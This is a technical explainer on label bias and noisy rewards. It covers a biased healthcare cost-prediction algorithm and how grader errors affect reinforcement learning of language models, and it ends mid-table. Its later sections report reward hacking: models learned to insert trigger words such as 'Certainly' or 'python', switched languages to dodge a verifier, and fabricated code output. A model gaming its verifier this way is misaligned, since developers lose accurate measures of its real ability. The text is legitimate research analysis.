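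Average scores did not reveal the problem either. Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.20 for white patients, so scoring both groups by need would have produced a much larger difference than the one observed. Black patients were on average at the 52nd percentile and white patients at the 50th, so the algorithm might even have seemed to favour Black patients slightly.

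Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by linking the scores to medical records, which included diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference associated in earlier research with about 30% higher mortality. They also had more severe kidney failure and anaemia. Because these measurements do not depend on what the insurer paid, the researchers could use them to find an error that was not visible in the cost data.

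Even comparing predictions with illness can miss the problem if only the averages are compared. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, reanalysed synthetic data that Obermeyer's group had released to protect patients' privacy. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35, close to the true average of 1.36. But the predictions were too low by 0.78 conditions for a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up about a third of the sample, and too high by 0.19 to 0.72 for the healthier groups.

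The racial gap in this analysis has two sources. The score underestimated how sick very ill patients of both races were, and 49% of Black patients' records fell in the underestimated third, compared with 33% of white patients' records. Within that third, the score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. Correcting the score for the sickest patients as a whole would therefore leave part of the gap.

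Doctors did little to correct the bias when they reviewed the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, the share would have been 26.9%.

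### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. None used race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
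|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group also accounted for 41% more of the chronic illness but 27% less of the spending, so a health system that cares only about spending would do worse with the new label.

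The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then worked together to replace the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The result is strong evidence that the choice of label caused most of the disparity, but it covers only the gap in recorded chronic conditions, not whether patients became healthier.

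Modenesi and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by fitting two models of the same type to the same features, a cost model that predicted costs and a health model that predicted chronic conditions. The cost model underestimated Black patients' illness, relative to white patients', by 0.47 conditions more than the health model did. The cost model also overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, which a check for racial bias alone would have missed. The comparison favours the health model, because the researchers judged both models by chronic conditions, the outcome the health model was trained to predict.

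A developer who has only cost data can sometimes do better by removing features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved when this helps. Let $m(x)$ be the expected label given the features $x$, and let $m(x,z)$ be the expected label after adding another feature $z$. Their theorem amounts to the statement that adding $z$ changes the mean squared error in predicting the true outcome by

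$$\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(m(x,z)\mid x)\big]-2\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(m(x,z),y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term measures how much the new feature spreads out the predictions for people who otherwise look the same. That spread increases the error unless it follows real differences in illness closely enough for the second term to outweigh the first.

In the earlier example, suppose half the patients with five conditions get full care and half get 70% of it. A model that has data on access to care predicts spending equivalent to 5 conditions for the first half and 3.5 for the second, so its mean squared error against the true count of five is 1.125. Without that data, the model predicts 4.25 for everyone, and the error falls by half, to 0.5625. The predictions are still too low on average, but the patients with poor access no longer rank below the others.

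The researchers saw a similar improvement in the synthetic care-management data. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 features and the other with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model left out past spending and demographic details, including race. At every programme size, it selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients.

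Developers usually cannot calculate the second term of the formula, because it requires the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting that outcome for a subset of people, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which features to leave out.

### Choosing among imperfect labels

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Doctors can record only the illnesses they have diagnosed, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may seem healthier than she is. Schubert and colleagues cite work showing that unequal testing can bias training labels. If doctors had missed more illness in Black patients than in white patients, the true gap would be larger than 26.3%, and the relabelled model would still rank some Black patients too low.

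How ill a patient is also differs from how much the programme would help them, much as a user's approval of a chatbot's answer differs from how much good the answer does. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the sickest patients will benefit most. Some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments. Measuring the benefit would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally in a randomised trial.

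These objections mean that a test score cannot determine which label to use, though some labels may still be better than others. In the table above, each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. A developer would therefore choose the cost model after comparing the three models on costs, but the health model after comparing them on chronic conditions.

The right label depends on the purpose of the decision. Spending is a reasonable label if the programme is meant to reduce spending. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that care management does not reduce costs overall, and that it mainly prevents sudden deterioration while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. That is a reason to predict avoidable emergencies or illness instead.

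Many developers now use emergency visits and hospital stays as labels. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* (2026) describes a combination of the two as standard in research on care management, because either event prompts staff to contact the patient. These labels also depend on access to care, perhaps in the opposite direction from costs, since people without a regular doctor may go to an emergency department instead. In Obermeyer's sample, Black patients made more emergency visits than white patients (0.35 a year against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94).

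*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) checked whether a model predicted emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays with equal accuracy across racial groups, and found some differences. This check can detect unequal errors in predicting hospital use, but it cannot show whether hospital use reflects need equally well in each group, for the same reason that the cost figures could not show the bias in costs.

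Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a way to compare labels before training the final model. They take the patients whom a label marks as high-risk and estimate how much data a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each racial group's records. If the label selects similar patients from both groups, the two estimates should be about the same. In a sample of 1,024 patients from the care-management data, the estimates differed by about 39% when high risk was defined by total costs, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero when it was defined by chronic conditions.

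The method needs little data, and its choice of label matched the earlier study's. But it tests whether the selected patients are similar, not whether they are the ones who need help. It could therefore pass a label that misses the same illnesses in both groups, or reject a good label if the groups really have different diseases.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) recommends looking for evidence against a model as well. The developer lists several acceptable proxies for the unobservable target and something the model should not predict, such as a sensitive attribute or an unintended outcome. A hospital could treat measures of illness as acceptable and spending unrelated to illness as unacceptable. If the score predicted that spending better than it predicted illness, the hospital would have a reason to reject the score, even without a perfect measure of need.

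Sometimes the evidence does not favour any one label. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compares ways of filling in the missing outcomes of the cardiac-arrest patients mentioned in the section on bail. It concludes that a principled choice among these methods may be impossible, so developers may have to consider the ethics of choosing arbitrarily.

Cost labels remain in use. UCLA's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* is a registered study of a cost-prediction model for a programme that contacts about 250 of the health system's roughly 480,000 primary-care patients each month. The programme's stated goal is to reduce the use of care, so predicted cost fits it better than it would fit a programme meant to reach the sickest patients. The programme could still miss people who use little care because they cannot get it.

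## Random mistakes in labels and automatic grading

Errors in a cost label depend on a patient's access to care, and more data do not remove them. Random errors are easier to handle. Suppose a clerk who enters diagnoses into a database misses one sick patient in five and marks one healthy patient in ten as sick, regardless of anything else about them. An analyst who knows these two rates can calculate how the errors change the averages and correct for them.

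### The gap between right and wrong answers

The same arithmetic applies to a program that grades a language model's answers. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts (and not, as earlier, a decision). Let $b$ be the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. An accepted answer earns a reward of $r=1$ and a rejected one earns $r=0$. A right answer therefore earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the expected gap between them is

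$$J=\mathbb E[r\mid \text{right}]-\mathbb E[r\mid \text{wrong}]=(1-b)-a=1-a-b.$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. A coin toss and a grader that accepts everything both have $J=0$.

With the clerk's rates, $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so $J=0.7$. The baseline in policy-gradient training removes the 0.1 that both kinds of answer receive. The average update then points in the same direction as with a perfect grader but is 70% as long. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which rescales the update again.

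A narrower gap takes more data to detect. Individual rewards still vary about as much as before, so the number of answers needed grows roughly as $1/J^2$. Detecting the gap takes about twice as many answers at $J=0.7$ and 100 times as many at $J=0.1$.

In supervised classification, the recorded rate of illness among patients with features $x$ is

$$P(\tilde y=1\mid x)=(1-b)\,P(y=1\mid x)+a\,\big(1-P(y=1\mid x)\big)=a+J\,P(y=1\mid x).$$

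If $J$ is positive, a higher true risk always gives a higher recorded risk, so the ranking of patients stays the same, but the decision threshold shifts. A patient whose true risk is 50% has a recorded risk of $0.1+0.7\times 0.5=45\%$. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 50% would treat only those with a true risk above 57%, and would miss those between 50% and 57%. A programme with a fixed number of places avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking.

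This result assumes that the model learns the average label among similar cases. A large neural network can instead store each training label, including the mistaken ones. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the training labels almost perfectly, although those labels could not help them classify new photographs.

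Networks tend to fit correct labels earlier than wrong ones, and some remedies make use of this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Co-teaching, which trains two networks side by side. Each network learns from the examples the other fits best, since those are the most likely to have correct labels. Other remedies leave the data unchanged and use the known error rates to correct the loss.

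### Slower learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether random grading mistakes only slow a language model's learning or also change the result. They considered one prompt, which the model answers wrongly with probability $p$, and followed the average effect of GRPO's updates in three steps.

1. An update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average advantages of wrong and right answers.
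2. That difference has size $J/\sigma(p)$, because GRPO divides the reward gap by the standard deviation of the rewards.
3. Converting the change in log-odds into a change in probability multiplies it by $p(1-p)$ again.

With $\eta$ for the step size, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad \sigma(p)^2=q(1-q),\qquad q=(1-b)(1-p)+a\,p,$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the grader accepts. Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign sets the direction. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, as they would with a perfect grader but more slowly. When $J$ is zero, the model drifts with the luck of sampling. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Nothing happens if $p=1$, since the model never produces a right answer for the grader to reward.

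Rad and colleagues show that with GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, training settles at a balance between the reward and the penalty. A smaller $J$ weakens the reward's influence on that balance, so noise both slows training and lowers the final accuracy.

They tested the theory without the penalty on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which wrote Python programs for 10,239 training problems. Unit tests decided whether each program worked, and the researchers then flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems at the first attempt. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

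| False-positive rate $a$ | False-negative rate $b$ | $J$ | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change agrees with the sign of $J$. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is surprisingly complete for a grader that is only slightly misleading. One possible reason is that the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit, which would add false negatives if the failing model wrote longer answers. The experiment does not show that noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy, because every run stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind.

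The two graders with $J=0.3$ also gave different results, and the one that made only false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues connect this with their calculation that late in training, errors shrink like $1/t^2$ without false negatives and like $1/t$ with them. But that calculation implies that the grader with only false positives should have done better. The factor $\sigma(p)$ explains the difference better because it describes early training, where these runs took place.

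If a model solves a problem 12.8% of the time and the grader accepts 70% of wrong answers, about 83% of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the grader instead rejects 70% of right answers, rewards are rare but all go to right answers, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies them. The equation predicts that the model learns at 23% of its speed without grading errors in the first case and 52% in the second. But the equation assumes very large groups of responses, and Rad's team used groups of eight, in which rejecting a right answer often leaves no reward to compare. Repeating the calculation for groups of eight gives 27% and 33%. Accepting wrong answers still slows learning more, as it did in the experiments, where the gains were 23% and 40% of the gain without grading errors.

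The same equation implies that the order reverses on problems the model solves more than half the time. Most answers to these problems are right, so a grader that rejects 70% of the right answers makes the comparison noisier than one that accepts 70% of the wrong ones. The coding experiment could not test this because average accuracy never rose above 21%.

### Random flips and wrong answer keys

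In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a random share of questions. The results only partly fit the theory. With 40% flipped, so that $J=0.2$, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where $J=0$, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J=0.4$ and the theory predicts only slower learning.

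How the flips are distributed within a group also matters. When Plesner and colleagues flipped every label in up to 15% of groups, the best validation reward stayed within two points of clean training. Flipping only 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although $J$ was higher, probably because individual flips create reward differences between equally correct answers. If all eight answers in a group are right, every advantage is zero whether the grader accepts them all or rejects them all. If it rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update discourages it even though it is right.

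In a third study, by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move a probability. Restoring clipping recovered about six points in a short test, so the training set-up probably caused part of the drop.

Unlike a flip, an error in the answer key makes the grader reject every right answer to that question and accept one particular wrong answer. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a dataset that used a model's own mistakes as the reference answers. Earlier work by Shao and colleagues had treated these answers as 100% wrong and found that training on them gave MATH-500 results within 5% of those from training on clean data.

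Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. A fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual inspection removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these than when trained on right answers. It also did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

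The incorrect answer keys were easy to match because they came from answers the model already tended to give. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. When it had several attempts at each problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

The researchers then studied mistakes that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters all did worse when trained on the uncorrected version than on the corrected one.

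*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder effect from a similar kind of noise. The researchers replaced a share of the reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Their main experiments used 2,048 problems that the model had solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts. With up to 30% of the reference answers wrong, most models stayed close to their results with correct answers. Above 30%, the outcome depended on the model and the subject.

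| Study | Model and task | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Rewards flipped for 40% of questions | 72.0%, against 75.9% clean |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Rewards flipped for 30% of questions | Collapse |
| Plesner and colleagues | Code with unit tests | 10% of single responses flipped | 3.0 to 4.7 points lost |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Several models | Independent flips, no clipping | 0.2 to 30.7 points lost |
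| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | Model's own mistakes as 10% of keys | 1.5 points lost |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | Model's own mistakes as 100% of keys | 8.5 to 10.0 points lost, by test |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | Random numbers as 100% of keys | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |
| Zhu and Kang | Five large models, database queries | Human errors in 62% of examples | 5.7 to 12.1 points lost |
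| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen, maths and science | Model's own mistakes as 70% of keys | Gains largely maintained |
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama, maths and science; Qwen, algorithmic puzzles | Model's own mistakes as 50% of keys or more | Generalisation deteriorates |

### How far the type of noise explains the disagreement

The two studies of wrong answer keys disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang compared training on wrong keys with training on clean ones, and found that models trained on wrong keys did worse at every noise level. Rahman and colleagues mainly asked whether a model still improved on new problems. A model that gained 25 points with wrong keys instead of 30 with clean ones would fit both findings. If some of Rahman and colleagues' replacement answers were right, their noise was also weaker than it looked. For example, if 16.4% were right, as in the other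 dataset, then a nominal 70% of wrong keys would actually be about 59%.

Wrong keys are also gentler than flips at the same percentage. For a question with a wrong key, $b=1$, and $a$ is the share $m$ of the model's wrong answers that happen to match the key. So $J=-m$ for that question, while a flipped question has $J=-1$. If a share $\gamma$ of all keys is wrong, the average over questions is

$$\bar J=(1-\gamma)-\gamma m.$$

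Suppose 70% of the keys are wrong and the model's most common mistake makes up 30% of its wrong answers. Then $\bar J=0.3-0.21=0.09$, weak but still positive. Flipping the rewards for 70% of questions would give −0.4. This helps explain how Qwen could improve with 70% wrong keys in one study and learn nothing when 50% of rewards were flipped in another. It also suggests that wrong keys do more harm to a model that keeps making the same mistake, because $m$ is larger.

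But the average is informative only if what the model learns from one question carries over to others. A model that memorises each answer separately learns wrong answers as readily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Llama, whose training reward on maths rose almost equally fast however many answer keys were wrong. In a separate test with eight training problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama came close to its maximum reward after 55 updates, while a maths-trained Qwen half its size took 302. Llama's written reasoning also supported its correct answers less often.

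Before reinforcement learning, the researchers then trained a base version of Llama on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. After both steps, reinforcement learning improved the model even with 70% wrong keys. Training on the worked reasoning alone led to no meaningful improvement under this noise, and the mathematical text followed by solutions without reasoning led to only modest gains. Since the keys were equally corrupted throughout, the type of noise cannot explain these differences, nor can it explain the contrast between Qwen and Llama under random flips.

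$J$ also doesn't explain every result when all the keys are wrong. It is then negative for every question that the model sometimes gets right, yet Qwen's accuracy on a single attempt ended slightly higher than it began. The rewarded answers were wrong but were in the box that the test's checker reads, so the model probably gained from learning the format. When the keys were random numbers, which rarely match any answer, the model should have learned almost nothing, but its accuracy ended well below its starting point. Rare accidental matches may have contributed. In Zhu and Kang's groups of 16, a single accepted answer gets an advantage of 3.9, so each match causes a large update in an arbitrary direction.

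### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can adjust the rewards to cancel their average effect. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The backward correction inverts the relation between true and recorded rewards:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{J}.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, an accepted answer gets a reward of $0.9/0.7\approx 1.29$ and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7\approx -0.14$. A right answer then averages $0.8\times 1.29-0.2\times 0.14=1$, and a wrong one averages 0. However, dividing by a small $J$ magnifies the randomness in each reward, making it ten times as large at $J=0.1$.

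The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate $b$. It replaces the rewards with weights of $b$ for an accepted answer and $b-1$ for a rejected one, here +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is $0.8\times 0.2-0.2\times 0.8=0$ for a right answer and $0.1\times 0.2-0.9\times 0.8=-0.7$, which is $-J$, for a wrong one. On average, training pushes down wrong answers without directly pushing right ones up or down, and right answers gain the probability that wrong ones lose.

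Cai and colleagues estimate $b$ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker, a small language model called TinyV. Suppose the main grader accepts 200 answers and rejects 800, and TinyV checks 80 of the rejected ones and finds five correct. Scaling up by ten gives about 50 wrongly rejected answers out of 250 correct answers, so $b\approx 50/250=20\%$. The random sample reveals errors that the ordinary process hides, just as a lender can discover wrongly rejected applicants by approving some at random. The estimate assumes that every accepted answer was right and that TinyV makes few mistakes.

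GRPO can cancel the backward correction completely, because its normalisation turns rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues avoid this by inserting the corrected values after normalisation.

If errors are random, the uncorrected update still points in the right direction on average. The backward correction mostly restores the update's length, and a larger step size would do much the same. The length matters more when a penalty pulls the model back towards a reference, because the correction then restores the balance between the update and the penalty. Cai and colleagues report that both the backward and forward corrections improved mathematical reasoning with artificial and natural grading errors, and that the forward correction was more stable when noise was heavy.

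Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong answer keys and gave it the true noise rates. With half the keys wrong, it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. Four other modified algorithms did no better, and models trained with any of the five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below those trained on clean data. On the database task, models trained with the correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the repaired data.

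The correction fails here because it uses one average rate for errors that depend on the question. If half the keys are wrong, $b$ is about 0.5 overall, but it is 0 for half the questions and 1 for the rest. The weights become +0.5 for every accepted answer and −0.5 for every rejected one. On a question with a wrong key, the update still rewards the wrong answer that matches the key and discourages the right one. Reversing that update would require knowing which keys were wrong, and a developer who knew that could remove them. Errors that depend on the wording or format of a response also break the assumption of a single rate.

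### Random rewards that raised Qwen's scores

A coin toss has $a=b=0.5$ and $J=0$, so rewarding answers by coin toss should not improve a model except by luck. But Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models made large gains on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards. Several other model families did not make similar gains. These rewards differ from the random answer keys described above because a coin toss accepts half of all answers, while a random key accepts almost none.

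Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was clipping, which at a common setting lets an update raise the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) by at most a fifth. A token with a 50% probability can rise to 60%, but one with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards would therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write, which could improve its accuracy if those tendencies are good.

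Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, analysed this mechanism mathematically and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. Clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but that alone did not raise accuracy. They also reported gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families. Their explanation is that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers to reward at random, so random rewards do it less damage. They cite a contrary study by Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement and attributed the reported gains to features of the algorithms and the evaluation.

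Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's original training data included test problems and their answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the beginning of each test problem and checked whether it could complete the text and give the answer. It showed signs of having memorised MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 did not. On LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaked problems, training with uninformative or wrong rewards raised Qwen's accuracy only marginally. Qwen improved on the same LiveMathBench questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the gains came more from better formatting than from better mathematics.

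Yan and colleagues also copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and traced the retrieval of memorised answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular units there raised or lowered the gains on contaminated tests. This is good evidence that memorised answers contributed to Qwen's scores. But part of it comes from models trained with incorrect rewards, which favour particular answers, unlike rewards assigned by coin toss.

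In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found improvement on synthetic arithmetic problems that did not exist when the model was trained, so contamination cannot explain it. They propose that random rewards can help when a model is already close to a skill, because almost any further training may then bring it out. They use the term "reachability" for what a model can attain from its present state under given limits on training.

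To test this, they took two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after 5 billion more tokens of more selective data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs. The results are for held-out arithmetic problems after 500 updates.

| Source of the stored answers | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best run |
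|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Both checkpoints were trained on the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that the coin happened to reward cannot explain why the later checkpoint gained more. This suggests that Chen's explanation is incomplete. Better answers may still help, and both checkpoints did gain more from the later one's answers.

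In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen the relevant behaviour only if something in the prompt triggers it first.

The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. In the second row of the table, one run gained 66.5 points, but the average gain was 4.5. Drift at $J=0$ would produce such a spread. Drift could also account for part of the average gain, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. Picking the best run also requires a test with correct answers, which reintroduces the information missing from the rewards.

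Clipping, contamination and reachability could all contribute, in different proportions for different models and tests. So a high score for Qwen on MATH-500 after noisy training is weak evidence that the noise did little harm, unless the same training also works on new problems and with other models. In Lv's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when half the questions had flipped rewards, so its success with 40% flipped evidently depended on the small amount of correct information that remained.

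## Grading mistakes that a model learns to trigger

Many of the mistakes real verifiers make depend on what a response contains, unlike random flips, so training can change how often the model triggers them.

### What real verifiers get wrong

Answer-matching programs use hand-written rules to compare a final answer with the answer key, and they mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, they may reject "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs on maths datasets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. One of them rejected 53% of correct answers on general-science questions.

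*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 maths responses that another such program had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so the share of right answers rejected could be much lower. In training runs on difficult questions, about 20% of all responses were right answers that the program rejected. Early in training, the program rejected all eight responses to half of the questions, while the language models rejected all eight for only 35%. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails, so on 15% of the questions the program's mistakes kept the model from learning from its right answers.

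Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and check the outputs, so they can accept a program that fails on other inputs. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran programs that had passed those tests on an expanded set of about 105 tests per exercise, and 15.3% failed. Zhang also cites an audit by Rajan of two collections of larger software tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Adding tests can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi report from the same audit that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution.

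A developer can also ask a language model to judge whether a response matches the answer key. Such judges accept more forms of a right answer, but they also tend to accept too many wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, a judge in the study by Cai and colleagues accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Exceptions include a maths reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

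### Damaged verifiers in an arithmetic task

These rates come from fixed sets of responses, so they do not show what a model learns from grading mistakes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a task where they could grade every response perfectly. The model had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained it on rewards from a verifier they had deliberately made inaccurate, and recorded its true accuracy throughout training.

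The experiment used two models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and sums that each model initially got right about 20% of the time. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after 500 updates.

| What the verifier did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
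| Rejected right answers that used a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo was still well behind when half of its right answers earned no reward. Systematic false negatives had little lasting effect because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. Every reward still went to a right answer, so each model only had to find a form that the verifier would accept. If a verifier rejects a whole subject, the model cannot learn that subject because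 no form of answer is accepted.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about update 50. All four responses to a question then usually earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stopped. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar loss of signal when a model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions made by coded rules. Rewards that checked only the outcome reached their maximum within a few steps.

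The word "python" was worse than "Certainly" because the model changed its whole method to use it. It wrote code it couldn't run, then made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. With "Certainly", the model mostly put the word in front of its usual working and could still get the answer right.

### Why some triggers stall training and others ruin it

A short calculation shows how a trigger spreads. Let $f$ be the share of responses that contain the trigger, and $p_0$ the accuracy of the responses without it. A verifier that accepts every response with the trigger and grades the rest correctly gives them average rewards of 1 and $p_0$. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an update raises the log-odds of using the trigger in proportion to

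$$f(1-f)(1-p_0).$$

With $p_0=0.2$, this is 0.084 for a trigger in 12% of responses and 0.008 for one in 1%, so the rarer trigger starts to spread about a tenth as fast. Meanwhile, the model gets better at arithmetic. When $p_0$ reaches 0.9, the trigger adds only 0.1 to a response's average reward, compared with 0.8 at the start, so a rare trigger may never become common.

The formula does not include the accuracy of responses that contain the trigger, because the verifier accepts them all. But that accuracy largely determines how accurate the model will be once the trigger has spread. Suppose two verifiers grade the same 1,000 responses, of which 200 are right. Each accepts every response containing a certain phrase and grades the others correctly.

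| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
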